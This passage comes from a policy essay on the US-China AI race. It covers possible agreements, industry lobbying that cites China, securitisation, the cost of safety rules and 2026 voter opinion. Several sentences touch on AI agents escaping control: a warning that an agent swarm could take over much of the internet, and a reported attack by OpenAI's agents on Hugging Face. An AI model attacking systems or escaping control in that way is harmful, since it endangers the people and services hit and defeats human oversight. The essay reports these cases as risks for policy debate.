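Amodei's plan runs into the same problem when it calls for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He considers outside evaluators working inside AI companies essential for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They could watch for automated research, which satellites can't detect. But the Chinese government might not trust an American evaluator's assessment of Anthropic, so an agreement between the two countries would need evaluators that both governments trusted, with similar access to DeepSeek and Alibaba.

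### A treaty or smaller deals

Rivals can agree on a good deal while they continue to compete. The options range from promises that cost almost nothing to MIRI's treaty.

| Agreement | What each country gives up | How its rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear weapons | Very little | It mostly couldn't |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Some secrecy | Compare the warnings with attacks it detects itself |
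| Safety tests before release | Some time and sales | Exchange results and repeat some of the tests |
| Limits on automated AI research | Perhaps the fastest way to get ahead | Evaluators inside companies and monitoring of chips |
| A cap on training compute | More powerful models | A chip register, inspections and monitoring devices |

The agreements that are easiest to reach do the least to slow the AI race. If the two countries agreed to warn each other about runaway AI agents, each would have a reason to comply even if it expected the other to cheat, because an agent might attack both of them. But a country that complied alone with a cap on compute could fall behind. Smaller agreements therefore don't show that a cap is possible.

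An incident channel and an exchange of test results could make it somewhat easier to agree on limits. The channel would give each government a staff of technical experts who know their counterparts. Exchanging test results would help the two sides agree on which abilities are dangerous, which they must do before they can agree on what to limit. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that this conversation about risk was "the low-hanging fruit". Whichever country is ahead, neither wants uncontrollable AI agents or the spread of biological and cyber weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, and Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover both.

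Starting small may be too slow. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, a dialogue whose next meeting took until November to arrange won't produce a treaty in time. A serious accident might speed up the talks, but only if it left both governments able to respond. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline within a year.

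Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with American rules and later expanding them into an international agreement. This would let the United States test evaluators and monitoring on its own companies before asking China to accept them. Some of the monitoring tools would be useful even if China never signed an agreement. For example, a register of advanced chips would help American officials catch smugglers, whether the government wanted to win the race or end it.

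## Is the argument used to avoid regulation?

A plan that starts with American rules depends on Congress passing them. Opponents of such rules have cited competition with China since at least 2018, with mixed success, against proposals as different as privacy laws and a voluntary testing scheme.

### From facial recognition to copyright

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Transformer recounts that he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He accepted that companies should get special consent for facial recognition, but said that if America restricted innovation in such areas, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer also captured his notes, which showed that if a senator suggested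 breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies.

Congress passed no general privacy law, but Illinois already had a law on biometric data, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it. In 2021 the company shut down the system that recognised faces in users' photos, with no visible harm to America's position in AI.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses the themes of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives often appealed to rivalry between countries. Some senators then repeated the idea that light regulation protects American values. One speaker warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Opponents of regulation could therefore cite China both as a rival that American rules would help and as an example of a country with too many rules.

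In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted works under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It argued that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not.

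OpenAI had other reasons to care about copyright. *The New York Times* had been suing it since December 2023 for training on the newspaper's articles, and losing would have been expensive whatever China did.

The Action Plan did not address copyright and left the question to the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and the next year it released some of the most capable models in the world. As far as outsiders can tell, the settlement delayed the company very little.

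### The campaign against state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, collect some of the arguments for this moratorium. The leader of a trade group called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by saddling developers with European-style regulations.

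The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Many Republicans opposed it, partly because they wanted their states to be able to protect children and artists from AI. Supporters then tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill. Transformer reported in early December that the measure was out of the bill, and a week later that Trump had signed an executive order instead. In the order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by himself.

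Supporters of the moratorium reasonably complained that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. But Congress could have solved that problem with one national law, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Many of the state laws also had little to do with frontier development. Colorado's was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it's hard to see how repealing it would help anyone build superintelligence before China does.

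### Sacks, Trump and testing before release

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March 2026, has been one of the most persistent opponents of regulation. In June 2025 he told a conference that Washington had to "let the private sector cook", according to FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*. He also gave an unusually clear definition of victory, saying that America would have won if its technology made up 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years. America could meet that target with fairly strict safety rules, as long as other countries kept buying its chips.

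In May 2026 Trump used the race argument against a voluntary scheme. He had planned to sign an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites reports that companies would have handed the models over 14 to 90 days in advance. Trump called off the ceremony hours before the planned signing. Binkley's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and reports that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

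Within two weeks, Trump signed a version of the executive order that asked for up to 30 days of review, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). His worry about China seems to have shortened the review but not stopped it.

Sacks warned soon afterwards against going further. He said America could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he also compared fears about AI to fears about climate change and called them "almost like a moral panic". But he conceded that Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon", and said the government should act if there was evidence of a real problem.

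On 12 June the administration's Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a much more abrupt step than a 30-day review. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning, according to the partisan news site Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Sacks, who had just said that every month counts, defended the administration the next day. In August, a draft executive order for an industry body that would regulate its own members stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

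After the Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks predicted on a podcast that they would create a federal department of AI and require its approval for every frontier model. In the remarks that Freedom Bunker reports, he objected that the department would censor opinions it disliked, and he didn't mention China. Someone who opposes a regulator for several reasons may still oppose it after learning that it wouldn't help China.

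Other officials have used the race argument against bans on new data centres. Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said in August that America couldn't refuse to build any and "just let China win", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Lee Zeldin warns against data center bans in US, citing China*. He accepted that local people had fair questions about water and electricity. Not all his fellow Republicans were persuaded. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, paused grid approvals for large data centres that same month.

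### "When the chips are down"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues traced this history in "When the chips are down" (2026). One of his co-authors summarised the research in Transformer. The article follows the race story from China's 2017 AI plan through the Biden and Trump administrations. It draws on speeches, testimony, advertisements and lobbying documents, and compares what people said about China with what they wanted from the government.

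The argument's supporters wanted very different things. Consumer technology companies wanted fewer rules, while defence companies wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Under Biden, people worried about AGI wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

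This is good evidence that the race argument is useful to people who make it. It's weaker evidence that they don't believe it, and Transformer accepts that some of them are sincere. It also doesn't show how much the argument affected decisions. The Pentagon might have bought the same software if nobody had mentioned China, and the Senate vote on the moratorium shows that a China argument can fail badly even with a great deal of money behind it. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said in a June 2026 discussion at Brookings that competition with China is not the main motive for most American policy, but that Americans rely on it as an argument because it is simple.

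Lobbyists have exaggerated foreign threats before. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had inside information and stood to gain from a policy of competing with other countries. The problem is worse with AI because companies know much more than the government does about what their unreleased models can do, so a senator who doubts a claim about the most advanced models often has to ask another AI company.

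### Securitisation

Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that there is an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Political scientists call part of what she describes securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their nation. If the audience accepts this, measures it would normally reject start to look necessary, and ordinary limits too risky to keep. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s.

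Legislators considering a rule that requires outside audits of new models would normally ask how many weeks the audits would take and how many accidents they might prevent. But if they believe the country's survival depends on beating China, even a week's delay seems to endanger the nation, and hardly any audit seems worth that risk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued this way in an essay against AI safety rules, where he called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

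In a review of writing about an "AI cold war" between the United States and China, He and Heeks conclude that securitisation largely drives the idea. Officials and commentators see AI as key to national security because armies as well as businesses can use it. Critics cited in the review say this view exaggerates China's abilities and encourages both countries to militarise.

The term describes how people argue, not whether they are right. Churchill also warned in the 1930s that Germany threatened national survival, and he was right. People who want to slow AI down often talk about survival too. When they say that AI could kill everyone, they are asking for exceptional measures just as much as people who say that China could enslave everyone. Sacks complained about this when he compared AI to climate change.

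Treating AI as a security issue doesn't always lead to deregulation. The same fear of China produced both the export controls on chips, which are among the strictest rules the AI industry faces, and the June order that took Anthropic's models offline. The race argument is therefore used to justify some regulation and to avoid other regulation. It tends to rule out any measure that would restrain American developers for the sake of safety.

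### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, grants that national security matters and asks whether deregulation provides it. He calls the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

- The speed gained by dropping rules produces a lasting lead.
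- Rules slow innovation down substantially.
- Racing ahead without rules makes the country safer overall.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The American lead is larger when measured in months, but a lead of seven or even twelve months is still temporary.

His evidence on the second assumption comes partly from environmental law. He cites a review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. This is evidence against the claim that all regulation is ruinous, but a factory that has to cut its emissions is in a somewhat different position from a laboratory trying to finish a model before a rival does. A delay of a few months could matter to the laboratory even if it cost hardly any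 money.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that if both superpowers drop their AI rules to keep up with each other, each becomes more vulnerable to accidents and attacks. In the near term, unregulated AI makes hacking and disinformation easier. Later, it could help small groups make biological weapons, which used to require a state laboratory. Eventually, countries racing to AGI could deploy systems that nobody can control.

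American rules don't bind Chinese developers, which weakens Abiri's case. If Chinese labs publish open-weight models a few months behind the frontier, a terrorist could eventually use one. American rules would delay the danger and give governments time to prepare, but they wouldn't remove it. Abiri's case is strongest for dangers that start inside American companies, such as a stolen model or a swarm of agents that escapes, because there the United States would be protecting itself from its own technology. The events of 2026 support him here, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without help from China.

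Arbel and Tokson, who are also law professors, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think an American lead is worth having but no different in kind from a lead in any other important industry. Governments regulate drugs and cars by weighing a rule's benefits against its costs, including any loss of competitiveness, and in their view AI should be regulated the same way. They also describe how quickly one company's discovery spreads to others. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

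They acknowledge that some leads last much longer. The West has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft and lithography machines for decades, because making them requires factories and know-how as well as ideas. They conclude that a country that wants a lasting lead should invest in chips and electricity. Such investment fits well with regulating how companies use those resources.

The title of *The AI Race Isn't Real* claims more than the paper's argument supports. The argument also assumes that automated AI research won't produce explosive progress. The paper gives reasons to doubt that it will, but if they are wrong, a small lead in AI might matter much more than a small lead in cars. The paper's response is that racing to build a system capable of such progress before anyone can control it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". This warning can't reassure a government that fears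 China will build one anyway.

### Self-interest on every side

A company that profits from the race argument may still be right, so checking the evidence is better than examining the company's motives. Motives do matter when outsiders can't check the evidence, for instance when a company's claim depends on secret models.

Some people who want America to win also want regulation. Anthropic supports both a large American lead and compulsory testing, and its money has helped elect candidates who favour stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* says Public First, a campaign group that Amodei and other safety advocates fund, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections.

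Critics call that self-interested as well. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of "manipulating genuine geopolitical risks" to get rules that would cement its dominance. The charge in Swanson's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment* is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape its rules to keep competitors out. When Amodei and other lab heads asked for slower development in September, Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but argues that it shouldn't become a pretext for entrenching American labs.

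The capture charge has some merit, because a rule that costs every company the same amount favors large companies, which can afford a team of lawyers when small ones can't. Rules that apply only above a high compute threshold mostly avoid this problem, because small companies don't reach it. These rules don't help a company that wants to release a powerful open-weight model, since it can't take the model back after a failed test. Whether they are an unfair burden on that company or a sensible precaution depends on how dangerous the model is.

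If both racing and slowing down serve the companies, then pointing out that someone stands to gain can't settle which policy is better. A more useful test is whether each side would accept a policy that hurts its own interests. Anthropic has asked for rules that would delay its own models. An opponent of regulation could pass a similar test by naming a safety rule they would support if it turned out to cause no delay. Sacks has come closest, by offering to act on evidence and supporting a single national rulebook in place of state laws.

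### Which rules would slow the frontier?

Opponents are right that rules can cost time. How much depends on whether a rule causes a single delay or slows research for as long as it is in force. If a rule causes a single delay of $D$ months and also slows research by a fraction $f$, then after $T$ months the country has lost

$$D + fT$$

months. Suppose that paperwork and audits slow research by 1 percent. After three years, the country has lost about 11 days. At 10 percent it has lost 3.6 months, and at 20 percent it has lost more than seven, which is about the size of the current American lead. A 30-day review before each release costs about a month in all if companies keep working on the next model in the meantime.

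There is very little direct evidence about what AI rules cost in speed, so the table gives only rough judgements.

| Rule | What it takes from developers | Likely effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | Some staff time | Almost none |
| Outside audits | Staff time and access to models | Small, if auditors work during development |
| Government review before release | Up to a fixed number of days | A single delay to releases, with research continuing |
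| Liability for harm | Money, after something goes wrong | Unclear, as it may make companies more cautious |
| Limits on particular uses, such as facial recognition | Some sales | Almost none |
| Paying for copyrighted data | Money and perhaps some data | Probably small |
| A freeze on new data centres | Computing power | Large if it lasts |
| Limits on compute or automated research | The fastest ways to improve models | Large, because that is the purpose |

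Most of the rules that companies and officials have opposed by citing China are in the upper part of the table, where the argument is weakest. Liability is the hardest to judge. Abiri argues that the real obstacle for companies is uncertainty about who will pay, and that clear rules would help them plan. Arbel and Tokson think liability would give companies a reason to take the time to test. If they are right, liability would slow development somewhat, though safety rules are meant to cause some delay.

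The race argument has real force, however, against a freeze on data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting all new construction until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, the economist Daniel Lacalle (2026) points out that a Congress that struggles to pass a budget could take a very long time to pass such a law. He says even the pause in Texas put almost 20 percent of planned American data-centre capacity at risk of delay.

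On his figures, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. China reports that its AI computing capacity grew by 146 percent in a year. If it kept growing that fast while the American total stayed the same, China would catch up in a little over two years. This is close to a worst case, because China may not get enough chips to sustain that rate. But a long national freeze could erase the American lead, while a law requiring companies to report accidents could not.

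But Lacalle overstates the present danger. He argues that how fast a country adds compute matters more than how much it has. By his own numbers, America's share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, higher than its share since 2022, even though local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in those months.

China's rules also weaken the claim that regulating AI means losing the race. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite their government's compulsory security assessments. In July, Sacks used the success of Chinese models to argue for minimal regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap, but not because America had too much regulation. America had hardly any federal regulation of AI.

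But the Chinese example can't show that every rule is harmless. China's assessments apply to products for the public and largely don't cover research, so they make a much stronger case for testing before release than for limiting compute.

### What voters want

When asked to choose, most Americans prefer AI safety rules to faster development. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, surveyed more than 3,000 adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while nine percent wanted AI developed as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The think tank strongly advocates competing with China, so it is hard to accuse it of steering respondents toward regulation.

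Voters were choosing between rules and speed, though, and the question left out the risk of losing to China, which makes slower development easier to accept. "Rules for AI safety and data security" also sounds pleasant, and supporting them in a poll requires no sacrifice from the respondent. The result shows that voters don't share the view that speed comes first, but not how much of the American lead they would give up.

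More recent surveys find a lot of worry about AI but don't test this either. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites several from 2026. In one by Pew, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll three quarters thought AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. A July poll reported by Attack of the Fanboy found that 78 percent of voters wanted to slow the building of data centres to deal with their effects on communities and the environment. But people can oppose data centres because of their electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence.

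Voters acted on these worries in the midterm elections of November 2026. In the NBC exit poll, as reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, and two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe how Democrats in Texas and Ohio, two states where data centre construction is booming, used unease about it to defeat sitting Republicans.

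The industry's candidates often lost close races despite its money. Leading the Future, a group that Andreessen and other investors fund to oppose strict regulation, spent at least $54 million. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races and included candidates backed by cryptocurrency groups. Industry-backed candidates lost nine of the first twelve races decided. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost.

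Public First did better with a harder set of races, winning 10 of 17. But in June it had lost the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in which it backed Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a main dispute between such groups is whether a federal law should override state ones, the same question the Senate had voted on the year before.

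The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters had many other reasons to be unhappy, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the race argument. Politicians had begun to shift toward regulation before the vote. In 2025 Cruz wanted to outrace China without imposing new rules on developers, but he spent part of 2026 negotiating with Democrats on a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models.
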